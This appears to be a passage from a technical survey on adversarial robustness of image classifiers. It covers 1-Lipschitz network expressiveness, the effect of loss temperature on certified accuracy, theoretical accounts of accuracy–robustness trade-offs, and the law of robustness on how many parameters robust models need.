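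### From functions to networks

A layer-by-layer constraint can prevent a network from computing the functions in these proofs. The standard example is the absolute value |x|, which has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. An ordinary ReLU network computes it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer maps x to the pair (x, −x), the second adds the two ReLU outputs, and each layer has a Lipschitz constant of √2. Scaling both layers down to a constant of 1 gives |x|/2, which has half the slope. According to Brau and colleagues, *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) showed that ReLU networks under such constraints cannot represent |x|.

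Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts numbers within small groups and is also called MaxMin when the groups have two numbers. Sorting rearranges numbers without shrinking them, so it doesn't reduce the slope. To compute |x|, the first layer produces (x/√2, −x/√2), and MaxMin puts the larger number first, giving (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). The last layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|. Both linear layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

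They then proved that GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, to any accuracy, on any compact set of inputs. The proof needs only two properties of this family of networks. First, the maximum or minimum of any two functions in the family is also in the family. Second, for any two inputs, and any two values that differ by no more than the distance between those inputs, some function in the family takes those values at those inputs. Béthune and colleagues apply this theorem to the signed distance function to obtain a network with zero error.

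The theorem does not cover the 1-Lipschitz networks that researchers usually train. It requires each row of the first weight matrix to have an ℓ2 length of at most 1, and the absolute values in each row of the later matrices to add up to at most 1. A single-output network that meets these conditions is 1-Lipschitz for ℓ2 perturbations, so the existence result holds for such networks. Most trained 1-Lipschitz networks instead limit every layer in the ℓ2 norm, often with orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths. Béthune and colleagues use these networks in their experiments and acknowledge in an appendix that no universal approximation theorem covers them. They add that neither they nor Anil and colleagues had come across a function that these networks could not approximate.

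#### A function that MaxMin networks cannot compute

Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, found a very simple function that MaxMin networks cannot compute exactly when every layer is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2. Its graph has the shape of the letter N:

- N(x) = x + 1 for x up to −1/2
- N(x) = −x for x between −1/2 and 1/2
- N(x) = x − 1 for x from 1/2 upwards

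Their proof uses the absolute value as the activation function, because a MaxMin network can be rewritten as one with absolute values. The first activation that isn't merely linear folds the number line at some point, so it gives the same output for two inputs at equal distances on either side of the fold. Any difference that this unit carried between the two inputs is lost, and later 1-Lipschitz layers can't restore it. If the inputs are δ apart, the network's outputs can therefore differ by at most cδ, where c is a fixed constant less than 1. But for distant inputs, the values of the N-function differ by δ − 2, which exceeds cδ when δ is large enough. The same argument also rules out every activation function made of two straight pieces, including ReLU.

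The N-function is also the signed distance function for a classifier with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. By the rescaling argument, a MaxMin network can still produce the right labels, but it can't provide the largest possible certificate at every input. So in this case the layer constraint reduces the certificates but doesn't limit the choice of boundaries, as Béthune and colleagues claim.

The proof concerns exact equality over the whole number line; for a bounded range, Prach and Lampert rely on an experiment. They trained small networks on 1,000 points between −3 and 3, and those with ReLU, MaxMin or absolute-value activations were still visibly wrong after 1,000 passes through the data. Prach and Lampert then designed an activation that is itself N-shaped, with two bends at positions the network learns. They proved that networks with this activation can represent every 1-Lipschitz function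 of one variable made of finitely many straight pieces.

This extra expressive power made almost no difference to image classification. With three kinds of linear layer, the new activation changed certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, from 60.6% to 60.7%, from 62.2% to 63.0% and from 62.3% to 62.2%. Prach and Lampert infer that a lack of expressiveness may not matter much in practice and that 1-Lipschitz networks may have other fundamental restrictions.

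#### Residual networks and several outputs

ReLU works better in a residual network, where each layer adds a correction to its own input. The layers that Murari and colleagues study compute

x − h · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b),

where W is a weight matrix, Wᵀ is its transpose, b is a bias and h is a step size between 0 and 2/‖W‖². Every such layer is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2. With one input, W = −1, b = 0 and h = 2, the layer computes x + 2 · ReLU(−x), which is exactly |x|. The researchers prove that networks of these layers can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a compact set, if they can be as wide and deep as necessary. They can also represent every such function exactly if it consists of finitely many linear pieces, which includes the N-function on any bounded interval.

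In this first construction, the matrix that feeds the input into the residual layers has no limit on its norm. The theorem considers only those networks that are 1-Lipschitz overall, so the architecture alone does not guarantee the bound that a certificate needs. Murari and colleagues resolve this with a second theorem, for fixed-width networks with norm-constrained linear maps between the residual layers. Every layer in these networks obeys a norm constraint, and the networks can still approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function.

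The case of several outputs is less clear. Brau and colleagues write that, as far as they know, the general case is unknown, but Murari and colleagues, whose paper they cite, state that their first theorem extends to functions with several outputs. A designer can handle separated classes without such a theorem by using a separate single-output network for each class to approximate minus the distance to that class. The correct score is then at least −δ, and every other score is at most −s + δ. The margin is therefore at least s − 2δ, and half of that is s/2 − δ, the same radius as with two classes. The open question is about a single network that produces all the scores under one joint bound, which is the usual design because the classes can then share most of their layers.

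### Fitting difficult boundaries

Béthune and colleagues tested the expressive power of a 1-Lipschitz network on an intricate boundary, the fourth stage in constructing the Koch snowflake fractal. One class was a ring between two snowflake-shaped edges, and the other was everything else. They computed the signed distance to the boundary at each point of a 400 × 400 grid and trained the network, with layers of 128 units, to reproduce it until the average error was below 1. The network followed the jagged outline closely. However, it was trained on the true distance at every grid point, in only two dimensions, whereas a classifier of photographs has only labels to learn from, in thousands of dimensions.

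Their second test used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, with every label replaced by a random one. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so a network can fit them only by memorizing the images. The network had about 4.3 million weights, in two orthogonal layers of 1,024 units and a final layer that produced a score for each category. It reached 99.96% accuracy on its training images and 1% on held-out images, as expected from guessing.

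The network's predictions of the memorized labels were often robust as well. With a loss designed to produce large margins, the network was 99.8% accurate on the training images, and its robust accuracy was 91% at a radius of 36/255 but only 19% at twice that radius. With cross-entropy, robust accuracy was 38% and 2% at these radii. A network can fit meaningless labels robustly because the images are still far apart. The researchers compare the resulting boundary to that of a nearest-neighbour classifier. So neither a Lipschitz bound nor a large certified radius on training images is evidence that a network will label new images correctly. The researchers address accuracy on new images with a separate bound on the number of training examples.

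### Why the loss function matters

If 1-Lipschitz networks can represent the necessary boundaries, their reputation for poor accuracy needs another explanation. Béthune and colleagues attribute it partly to a setting of the loss function that most people leave at its default. For a score f(x) and a label y of +1 or −1, the cross-entropy loss is

log(1 + e^(−τ · y · f(x))),

where τ is called the temperature. (Elsewhere in machine learning, the temperature usually divides the scores. Here it multiplies them.) Standard software sets τ to 1. An ordinary network can compensate for any value of τ by scaling its scores up or down, but a 1-Lipschitz network can't scale them up beyond its bound.

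With one class at 0 and the other at 1, the best 1-Lipschitz scores are −1/2 and 1/2. At τ = 1, these scores give a loss of 0.47, not far below the 0.69 of a score that is zero everywhere. At τ = 10, they give a loss of 0.007. A researcher who saw only the first loss might conclude that the network was too weak for the task.

A low temperature can also favour the wrong classifier. When τ is close to zero, minimizing the loss amounts to maximizing the average of y · f(x). Each certificate is added to this average if the predicted label is right and subtracted if it is wrong, so large certificates at some inputs can outweigh errors at others.

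Béthune and colleagues construct an extreme case on the number line, with 20 points of one class at 0, 4, 8 and so on, and 20 of the other at 3, 7, 11 and so on. The classes are 1 apart, so some 1-Lipschitz score labels all 40 points correctly with a radius of 1/2. But the score with the highest average must rise by 3 from each point of the first class to the next point of the second, and it can fall by only 1 before the next pair. It therefore climbs overall from left to right, and no threshold separates the classes. The researchers give its best accuracy as 52.5%. A score that falls by the full 1 in every gap reaches 55%, which is still little better than guessing.

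The same effect appears in their experiments on CIFAR-10. The table gives percentages for a 1-Lipschitz network with 1.6 million parameters, trained on the full training set without data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the images). The radii are ℓ2 distances.

| Temperature τ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.79 | 30.75 | 9.96 | 2.04 |
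| 4 | 62.07 | 42.89 | 25.53 | 13.08 |
| 2 | 56.83 | 44.56 | 32.98 | 23.13 |
| 1 | 50.97 | 43.31 | 36.15 | 29.26 |
| 0.5 | 44.97 | 39.80 | 34.78 | 30.35 |
| 0.25 | 40.64 | 37.03 | 33.46 | 29.74 |

Clean accuracy is highest at τ = 8, but certified robust accuracy peaks at τ = 2 for the smallest radius, τ = 1 for the next and τ = 0.5 for the largest. Some values are poor choices overall. Lowering τ from 8 to 4 reduces clean accuracy by less than a point and adds 12 points of certified accuracy at 36/255, whereas lowering it from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces both clean accuracy and certified accuracy at all three radii.

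A higher temperature also needs more data. With the full training set, clean accuracy is about 12 points higher at τ = 8 than at τ = 1, but with only 2% of the images it is slightly lower (37.78% at τ = 8 and 38.50% at τ = 1).

In another experiment, with data augmentation and a smaller network of 0.4 million parameters, Béthune and colleagues varied the settings of three loss functions: cross-entropy, the hinge loss (which penalizes any score that falls short of a chosen margin), and the hinge loss with the average certificate added. They found a frontier along which higher clean accuracy meant lower certified accuracy at 36/255. The highest clean accuracy on it was 88.2%. This weakens the case that the constraint itself makes networks inaccurate, but it doesn't show that constrained networks match ordinary ones in practice. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Yang and colleagues trained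 reached 93.81%, although it was also much larger.

### Where a trade-off has to begin

Béthune and colleagues conclude that the 1-Lipschitz constraint causes no loss of expressive power for classification. Accuracy and robustness can still conflict, because robustness can increase only up to a point for a given accuracy on the training data. Beyond that point, a classifier has to make more errors to become more robust.

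Suppose that 90% of inputs are at 0, with one label, and 10% are at 1, with the other. A classifier can be robust at both points up to a radius of 1/2. At a radius of 0.8, it can be robust at only one of them, so robust accuracy is at most 90%, but clean accuracy can still be 100%, for example if the boundary is at 0.9. At a radius of 1.5, a classifier that is robust at 0 must mislabel the point 1, so its clean accuracy also drops to 90%. Robust accuracy therefore has to fall once the radius exceeds half the separation distance, but clean accuracy doesn't have to fall until the radius reaches the full distance.

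On CIFAR-10, the closest training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞. The ℓ2 distance between two images is never smaller than their ℓ∞ distance, so images with different labels are at least 0.212 apart in ℓ2 too. This guarantees that perfect robustness is possible at an ℓ2 radius of 0.106, but the usual radius is 36/255 (about 0.141), so the ℓ∞ measurement alone doesn't establish that it is possible there. Still, 0.141 is less than 0.212, so robustness at the usual radius doesn't require misclassifying any of the measured images. The distances between these images therefore can't explain why clean accuracy in the table falls by 6 points between τ = 8 and τ = 2, the best setting for that radius.

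The frontier also depends on the size of the network. Béthune and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz networks of several widths on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey images of clothing. At a given width, a network's final position on the frontier depended on the last value of τ and hardly at all on earlier ones. Two networks that started at τ = 1 and τ = 4 and both finished at τ = 2 reached 77.5% and 77.2% accuracy on held-out images and gave the same label to 93.5% of them. Wider networks had higher accuracy and larger average certificates, so the narrower ones had not reached the limit set by the distances between the images.

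## The view that accuracy and robustness conflict

If the distances between images don't explain why robust networks are less accurate, the reason may be the patterns that accurate networks rely on. Tsipras and colleagues argue that some of the patterns that help classify ordinary images are so faint that an attacker can reverse them. Ignoring these patterns makes a classifier less fragile but causes it to make more mistakes on ordinary images. If they are right, no training method could make a classifier both as accurate and as robust as possible.

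### Weak features

Their example has two equally likely labels, +1 and −1, and each input is a list of d + 1 numbers, or features. The first feature equals the label with probability p and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the other d features is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of η when the label is +1 and −η when it is −1.

Suppose that p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 (for the label +1) and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. The strong first feature matches the label only 95% of the time, so a classifier has to use the weak features to do better than that.

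An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of ε = 0.06 can subtract 0.06 from every weak feature of an input labelled +1. The weak features then have a mean of −0.03, exactly as if the label were −1, and a classifier that averages them is wrong 99.9% of the time. The attack can't change the sign of the strong feature, because that would take a change of at least 1.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that this problem affects every classifier. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and ε is at least 2η, robust accuracy is at most

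δ · p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. If the strong feature matched the label only 70% of the time, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy would have at most 2.3% robust accuracy.

The proof compares two cases that a classifier can't distinguish. In the first, the input is unaltered, and its strong feature indicates the wrong label while its weak features indicate the right one. In the second, the strong feature indicates the right label, but an attack has made the weak features indicate the wrong one. In both cases, the strong and weak features indicate different labels, and the classifier has to follow one or the other.

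A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can afford errors on 1% of inputs. The strong feature is misleading in 5% of inputs, so the classifier can side with it in at most a fifth of disagreements. Under attack, it then gets at most a fifth of the inputs with a correct strong feature right, and 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. (In the other 5%, both kinds of feature point to the wrong label after the attack. A classifier could get these right only by contradicting both, which would cost too much clean accuracy to be worthwhile.)

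A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy for any ε below 1. Robustness therefore lowers clean accuracy by about 5 points in this example. More training data would not prevent this drop, because the theorem also applies to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

#### Evidence from images

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a linear classifier that distinguishes fives from sevens in MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, whereas adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did. Adding less correlated pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, as the theory predicts.

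They also trained larger networks against ℓ∞ attacks of different sizes. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 92.20% with ordinary training, 89.64% with adversarial training at 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. On MNIST, adversarial training at a radius of 0.1 did not reduce clean accuracy, but at 0.3 it reduced it from 99.31% to 97.37%. These results are consistent with the explanation based on weak features, but they would also be expected if adversarial training generalized poorly, as Yang and colleagues believe.

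One objection to this view is that people recognize images accurately and aren't fooled by small perturbations, so a classifier with both properties must exist. Tsipras and colleagues reply that there is no firm evidence that people have both properties. Machines already outperform people on some image benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore.

### Alternating intervals

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TRADES, gives an example in which the most accurate classifier is the least robust. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into intervals of width ε that are labeled alternately negative and positive.

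A classifier that labels every interval correctly makes no errors on unaltered inputs. But every input is within ε of an interval with the other label, so an attacker can always change the prediction, and robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has 50% clean accuracy, and no attack can change its prediction, so its robust accuracy is also 50%, the highest possible in this example.

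Zhang, Xing and colleagues describe the choice by splitting robust error into the ordinary error rate and the boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. The accurate classifier has an ordinary error of 0 and a boundary error of 1, and the constant classifier has an ordinary error of 1/2 and a boundary error of 0. Increasing the weight of the smoothness penalty in TRADES moves the solution from the accurate classifier towards the constant one.

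This conflict depends on the attacker being able to move an input across a whole interval. If the intervals were 0.1 wide and the attacker could move inputs by only 0.01, the accurate classifier would be vulnerable only within 0.01 of the nine borders between intervals, so its robust accuracy would be 82%.

### The reply from separation

Yang and colleagues object that the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues is not r-separated. A normal distribution can produce any value, and the strong feature is sometimes wrong, so the same input can occur with either label. The same objection applies to the alternating intervals, because neighbouring intervals touch. (Hongyang Zhang, the first author of the TRADES paper, is also a co-author of the paper by Yang and colleagues.)

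They also point out that the theorem requires ε to be at least 2η. In the numerical example, an attacker with ε = 0.01 instead of 0.06 can only reduce the mean of the averaged features from 0.03 to 0.02. The averaging classifier would still be right 97.7% of the time, so it would be both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues add that typical attacks on images use an ε well below the measured r, and they conclude that the conflict is not intrinsic to image classification.

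However, η is half the distance between the average values of a feature in the two classes, whereas r is half the distance between the two closest inputs with different labels. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from the distribution with 10,000 weak features, two inputs with different labels differ in each weak feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Even for the closest such pair, at least one of the 10,000 differences is almost certainly greater than 4. The ℓ∞ separation of the sample would therefore be over 30 times 2ε, although the classes overlap completely.

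Yang and colleagues would thus have found these classes separated too if they had measured them as they measured CIFAR-10. They are right that the theorem doesn't apply to classes with separated supports. But large distances between sampled images don't rule out weak features of the kind Tsipras and colleagues describe.

### Separated classes with errors nearby

A different argument applies even if the supports are known to be separated. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first known as "Adversarial Spheres", makes this argument using two classes that are the surfaces of concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3. Most of its experiments use 500 dimensions.

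The classes are 0.3 apart in ℓ2, so a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. For example, the score 1.15 − ‖x‖ is 1-Lipschitz, positive on the inner sphere and negative on the outer one, and has a certified radius of 0.15 at every point on both spheres.

The researchers trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points. It made no errors on 20 million test points. They then started from random points on the inner sphere and searched along its surface for errors, and they found one at an average distance of only 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on this sphere were 1.25 apart. The network's errors were therefore too rare to appear in a very large test set, but close to a typical point. (The distance of 0.18 is still greater than 0.15, so these errors alone don't show that the network fails at the radius a perfect classifier can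 guarantee. An attack that could leave the sphere might find closer errors.)

#### The bound

Gilmer and colleagues prove that any classifier with some errors on the inner sphere has the same problem. If it mislabels a share μ of the sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. For an error rate of 1%, this value is 2.33. The average distance is then at most about 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.04 in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image.

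The bound holds because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator. Errors are as far as possible from the other points when they all lie in a cap around one pole. Each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.045 when n = 500. A cap with 1% of the surface must therefore extend from the pole down to a height of about 0.10 above the equator, and most other points are only slightly further down.

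The researchers trained 60 networks, using three architectures and training sets of different sizes, and measured distances close to this bound. The distance to the nearest error was about the same for a network with eight hidden layers and 29 million parameters as for a much simpler one with the same error rate. The networks were therefore vulnerable because they made errors, not because those errors were arranged unusually badly.

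#### What perfection requires

The bound does not apply to a classifier without errors, and Gilmer and colleagues trained one. Its single hidden layer squares its inputs, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, one for each axis. The classifier is perfect if every coefficient is between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. With unlimited training data, all the coefficients were in this range. With a million training points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were outside the range. At a typical point, the effects of the coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out, but an attacker can move the point towards an axis whose coefficient is outside the range.

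*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) presents a method that needs only a modest amount of data to produce a classifier for the same problem that makes almost no errors, even under attack. The method works because two random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart, so points on the inner sphere are noticeably closer to one another than points on the outer sphere are. A better method can therefore overcome the difficulty on the spheres, although real image classes don't have such a regular structure.

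Accuracy and robustness don't conflict in this example because, as Tsipras and colleagues note, perfect accuracy is enough for perfect robustness. But robustness requires extremely high accuracy. For the average distance to the nearest error to be 0.15, the error rate can be at most about 0.04% in 500 dimensions and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ in 3,072 dimensions. The second rate is too small for any test set to distinguish from zero.

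### Other concentration results

The spheres are an example of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional distributions, any set that isn't extremely improbable is close to almost every point. Several researchers have used this property to derive limits on how robust classifiers can be on broader kinds of data.

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, extends the result to any class whose distribution satisfies a condition called Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality. Normal distributions and uniform distributions on spheres do. For a class with noise level σ, and a classifier that mislabels a share μ of it, the critical perturbation size is

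σ · √(2 log(1/μ)).

Beyond this size, the highest possible robust accuracy on the class falls rapidly towards zero. With a 1% error rate, the critical size is about 3.0σ, and at 5.2σ robust accuracy is at most 10%. If the class is a normal distribution with 3,072 independent features, a typical input is about 55σ from the average, so 5.2σ is a small change. The theorem applies to each class separately, so it holds however far away the other classes are. But as in the spheres example, it applies only if the classifier makes some errors.

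Dohmatob also gives a version for ℓ∞ attacks, in which the critical change to each feature is smaller by a factor of √n. This version cannot hold for every classifier. Suppose a classifier misclassifies inputs from a normally distributed class only when one particular feature is more than 2.33σ above its mean, which happens for 1% of inputs. An attacker must then change that feature of a typical input by about 2.33σ, however many other features there are. Concentration in ℓ2 therefore doesn't guarantee that a small ℓ∞ attack will succeed.

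*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives a limit on robustness that applies even to perfect classifiers. The paper assumes that a generator produces each image from a list of independent standard normal numbers, as many image-generating networks do. If the generator has Lipschitz constant L and no label covers more than half of the images, at least 80% of images are within 2L of an image with a different predicted label. When the list is long and the generator is smooth, 2L is small compared with the typical size of an image.

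Such a generator cannot produce separated classes. Its images change gradually with its input, so the label has to switch between images that are almost identical. Fawzi and colleagues state their theorem for a broader set of generators, including some that jump. But if the classes are a distance s apart, the generator must jump by at least s wherever the label changes, and the theorem gives no limit for perturbations smaller than s. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision is robust to small perturbations, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with a long list of inputs.

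Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, assume instead that each class is spread over a substantial part of the space of possible images. They measure the spread by U, the highest probability density of the class, which is 1 if the class is uniform over all possible images and larger if it occupies less of the space. For a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the space, a random image is either misclassified or vulnerable to an ℓ2 perturbation of size ε with probability at least

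1 − U · e^(−2πε²)/(2πε).

When U = 1 and ε = 1, this probability is 99.97%. But U can be enormous for real images. If a class used only half the brightness range of each value in a CIFAR-10 image, U would be at least 2³⁰⁷², and the bound would give no information until ε reached about 18. That is roughly ten times the largest ℓ2 change the usual ℓ∞ attack can make. The same formula holds for ℓ∞ perturbations, but at ε = 8/255 it gives a negative probability even when U = 1, so it guarantees nothing. The researchers give a tighter version for classes that receive a very small share of the space, but they show that their ℓ∞ results can't be improved much in general.

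### Whether images meet the assumptions

Real images are much less evenly spread than points on a sphere. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so images occupy a tiny part of the available space. High dimension alone doesn't make images vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues illustrate this by replacing each pixel in MNIST images with a block of identical pixels. This adds thousands of dimensions, but the perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier grows in proportion to the ℓ2 size of the images.

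Shafahi and colleagues also compared enlarged MNIST images with CIFAR-10 images, which have almost the same number of values (3,136 and 3,072). Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They suggest that photographs are more varied and so have a smaller U, which lowers the limit on any classifier's robustness. They acknowledge that nobody can know the exact distribution of real images, or the limit that follows from it.

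Gilmer and colleagues tested on MNIST whether a small error rate forces errors to be close to most images, as it does on the spheres. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors from the 1% of images furthest along the direction in which the images vary most. The average ℓ2 distance from a test image to this set was 6.59, compared with 1.3 to the nearest error of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate. An error rate of 1% therefore doesn't force errors to be as close to MNIST images as this network's errors were.

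An adversarially trained network had a higher error rate of 1.4% but an estimated average distance of 5.0, nearly four times that of the ordinary network. The true distance could be smaller, because an attack may miss the nearest error. Researchers can therefore make a network much more robust on MNIST without first making it more accurate, although this is impossible on the spheres once a network reaches the bound.

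*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) gives a theoretical example with two classes on a sphere in 100 dimensions. If one class occupies a small region and the other covers the rest of the sphere, some small perturbations can change the label, but if both classes occupy small regions, a classifier can be robust to much larger perturbations. If real image classes are also confined to small regions, the impossibility results don't rule out a robust classifier for them.

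The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues assumes overlapping classes and an ε of at least 2η, and the example of alternating intervals assumes classes that touch and an ε as wide as an interval. The results of Fawzi and colleagues and of Shafahi and colleagues apply to perfect classifiers, but only when the classes are connected or too spread out to be far apart. None of these results rules out a robust classifier for classes that are more than 2ε apart. The results of Dohmatob and of Gilmer and colleagues apply to separated classes if the classifier makes some errors and each class is concentrated in the attacker's norm. A perfect 1-Lipschitz classifier still exists for such classes, but training would have to eliminate errors too rare to show up in any test set.

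## The view that robust classifiers exist but need far more parameters or data

The classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof is perfect only if it is built using every image that could belong to each class. Some researchers accept that such a classifier exists but doubt that anyone can build or learn one with reasonable resources. They have proved theorems that estimate how many parameters and training examples a robust network needs.

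### The law of robustness

A model with about n parameters can usually fit n training labels, just as solving n equations usually takes n unknowns. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves that a smooth fit takes about d times as many parameters, where d is the number of values in each input. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million, the number of values in the training set.

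Their theorem covers models that fit noisy labels more closely than the noise should allow. Let σ² be the noise level, which is the average squared error that remains even if one predicts the average label for every input. Suppose a model with p parameters has a training error of at most σ² − γ. With high probability, its Lipschitz constant in ℓ2 is then at least of order

(γ/σ) · √(nd/p),

apart from logarithmic factors. With one parameter per training input, this bound grows like √d. To keep the Lipschitz constant from growing with d, the model needs about nd parameters.

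The theorem has three main assumptions. The model's outputs must change gradually with its parameters, and the parameters can't be extremely large, because otherwise a few of them could store the whole training set. The labels must be noisy (σ² > 0). The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function with Lipschitz constant L is rarely far from its mean. The probability that it differs from its mean by t or more is at most 2e^(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. This is a form of concentration of measure, which Gilmer and colleagues used on spheres. Normal distributions satisfy isoperimetry, and the theorem also allows mixtures of a limited number of distributions that do.

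The proof is simplest when the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1, and the model must fit them exactly. Let f be a function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before seeing the data. Since +1 and −1 are 2 apart, at least one differs from the mean of f by 1 or more. By isoperimetry, f takes that value at a random input with probability at most about e^(−d/L²), ignoring constants. About half the labels have that value, so f fits all n labels with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²).

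A model with p parameters offers many candidate functions. If each parameter has B distinguishable settings, there are B^p of them, so the probability that at least one fits is at most about

e^(p log B − nd/L²).

This is close to zero unless L² is at least about nd/(p log B), which is the law apart from constants.

Bubeck and Sellke also show that nd parameters are nearly enough. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so a function can fit the labels by adding up smooth bumps, one centered at each training input with a height equal to its label. The sum has a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with d, and it takes n(d + 1) numbers to specify. For data of this kind, storing the training set therefore uses close to the fewest parameters needed to fit noisy labels smoothly.

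The factor d depends on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and, according to *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026), obtains a lower bound on the slope of order √(n/p) for any bounded set of inputs. Under that bound, a constant slope requires only about n parameters. A second lower bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters and grows like n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, this factor is 50,000^(1/3072), or about 1.004, so the second bound barely restricts the slope.

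#### The estimate for MNIST

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments in which Madry and colleagues trained robust MNIST networks of different sizes. Robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so a rule of one parameter per image would predict far smaller networks. Using the number of pixels, 784, as d gives nd of about 47 million, which is too high. But handwritten digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, so Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives nd of roughly 1 to 10 million.

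They made a similar estimate for ImageNet and predicted that good robust models would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

They call the comparison highly speculative. Their range for the effective dimension spans a factor of ten, and the experiments measured accuracy on new images under ℓ∞ attacks, whereas the law concerns training error and slope in ℓ2. The estimate also sets the law's unknown constants to 1. Peter's proof gives explicit but unoptimized constants. With those constants, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant for 784 pixels, one parameter per image and c = 1 is below 0.03. Any function that equals +1 and −1 at two points no more than 2 apart has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1, so this bound rules out nothing. The law describes how the necessary size grows with n and d, but it can't yet be used to calculate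 how large an MNIST network has to be.

#### Why separated classes may escape

The law weakens as label noise decreases, and it gives no bound when there is no noise. The improvement γ can't exceed σ², so the factor γ/σ is at most σ. The number of parameters needed for a given slope is proportional to (γ/σ)². If 2% of ±1 labels are wrong, σ is 0.28, and the number needed falls to about 8% of its value at σ = 1.

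Separated classes can have very simple boundaries. If one class is the point 0 and the other is the point 1, the score x − 1/2 fits any number of training examples with two parameters. Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge that without label noise, a small model could be smooth and perfectly accurate. To apply their law of robustness to MNIST, they tentatively count as noise the few per cent of images that reasonably good networks misclassify. But an image that is hard for a network can still have a definite label, and the proof doesn't cover such images. They believe a version of the law may hold without noise, but proving it would require analysing how models are trained.

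They also point out that the law doesn't apply if training stops when the model's error reaches the noise level. This fits Rice and colleagues' finding that early stopping reduces overfitting in robust training. Compressing a large robust network into a small one doesn't avoid the law, because nearly the same bound applies to the small network.

The law applies to scores that must match the labels numerically, but rescaling a classifier's scores changes their slope without changing the labels it assigns. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. It proves that if a classifier with p ≥ n parameters fits the training labels well, this average is at most of order √(p/(nd)) when d is large. A classifier with about n parameters must then have a boundary very close to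 typical inputs, and keeping the average distance constant as d grows again takes about nd parameters.

However, their theorem assumes that every classifier in the model class has an error rate above some fixed level, either because the labels are noisy or because none of the classifiers is exactly right. This assumption fails if the image classes are separated and the model class contains a classifier that labels them perfectly, so the classification version has the same exception as the original law.

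### Fitting separated training images

Robustly fitting noiseless labels can still require many parameters if the labels follow no simple pattern. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, prove that a ReLU network with about Nd nonzero weights, ignoring logarithmic factors, can fit any N d-dimensional training inputs from two r-separated classes and be robust at any radius below r/2. They also prove that some datasets need at least about √(Nd) weights. The gap between these bounds is wide: for a dataset with the size and dimension of CIFAR-10, they are about 154 million and 12,000.

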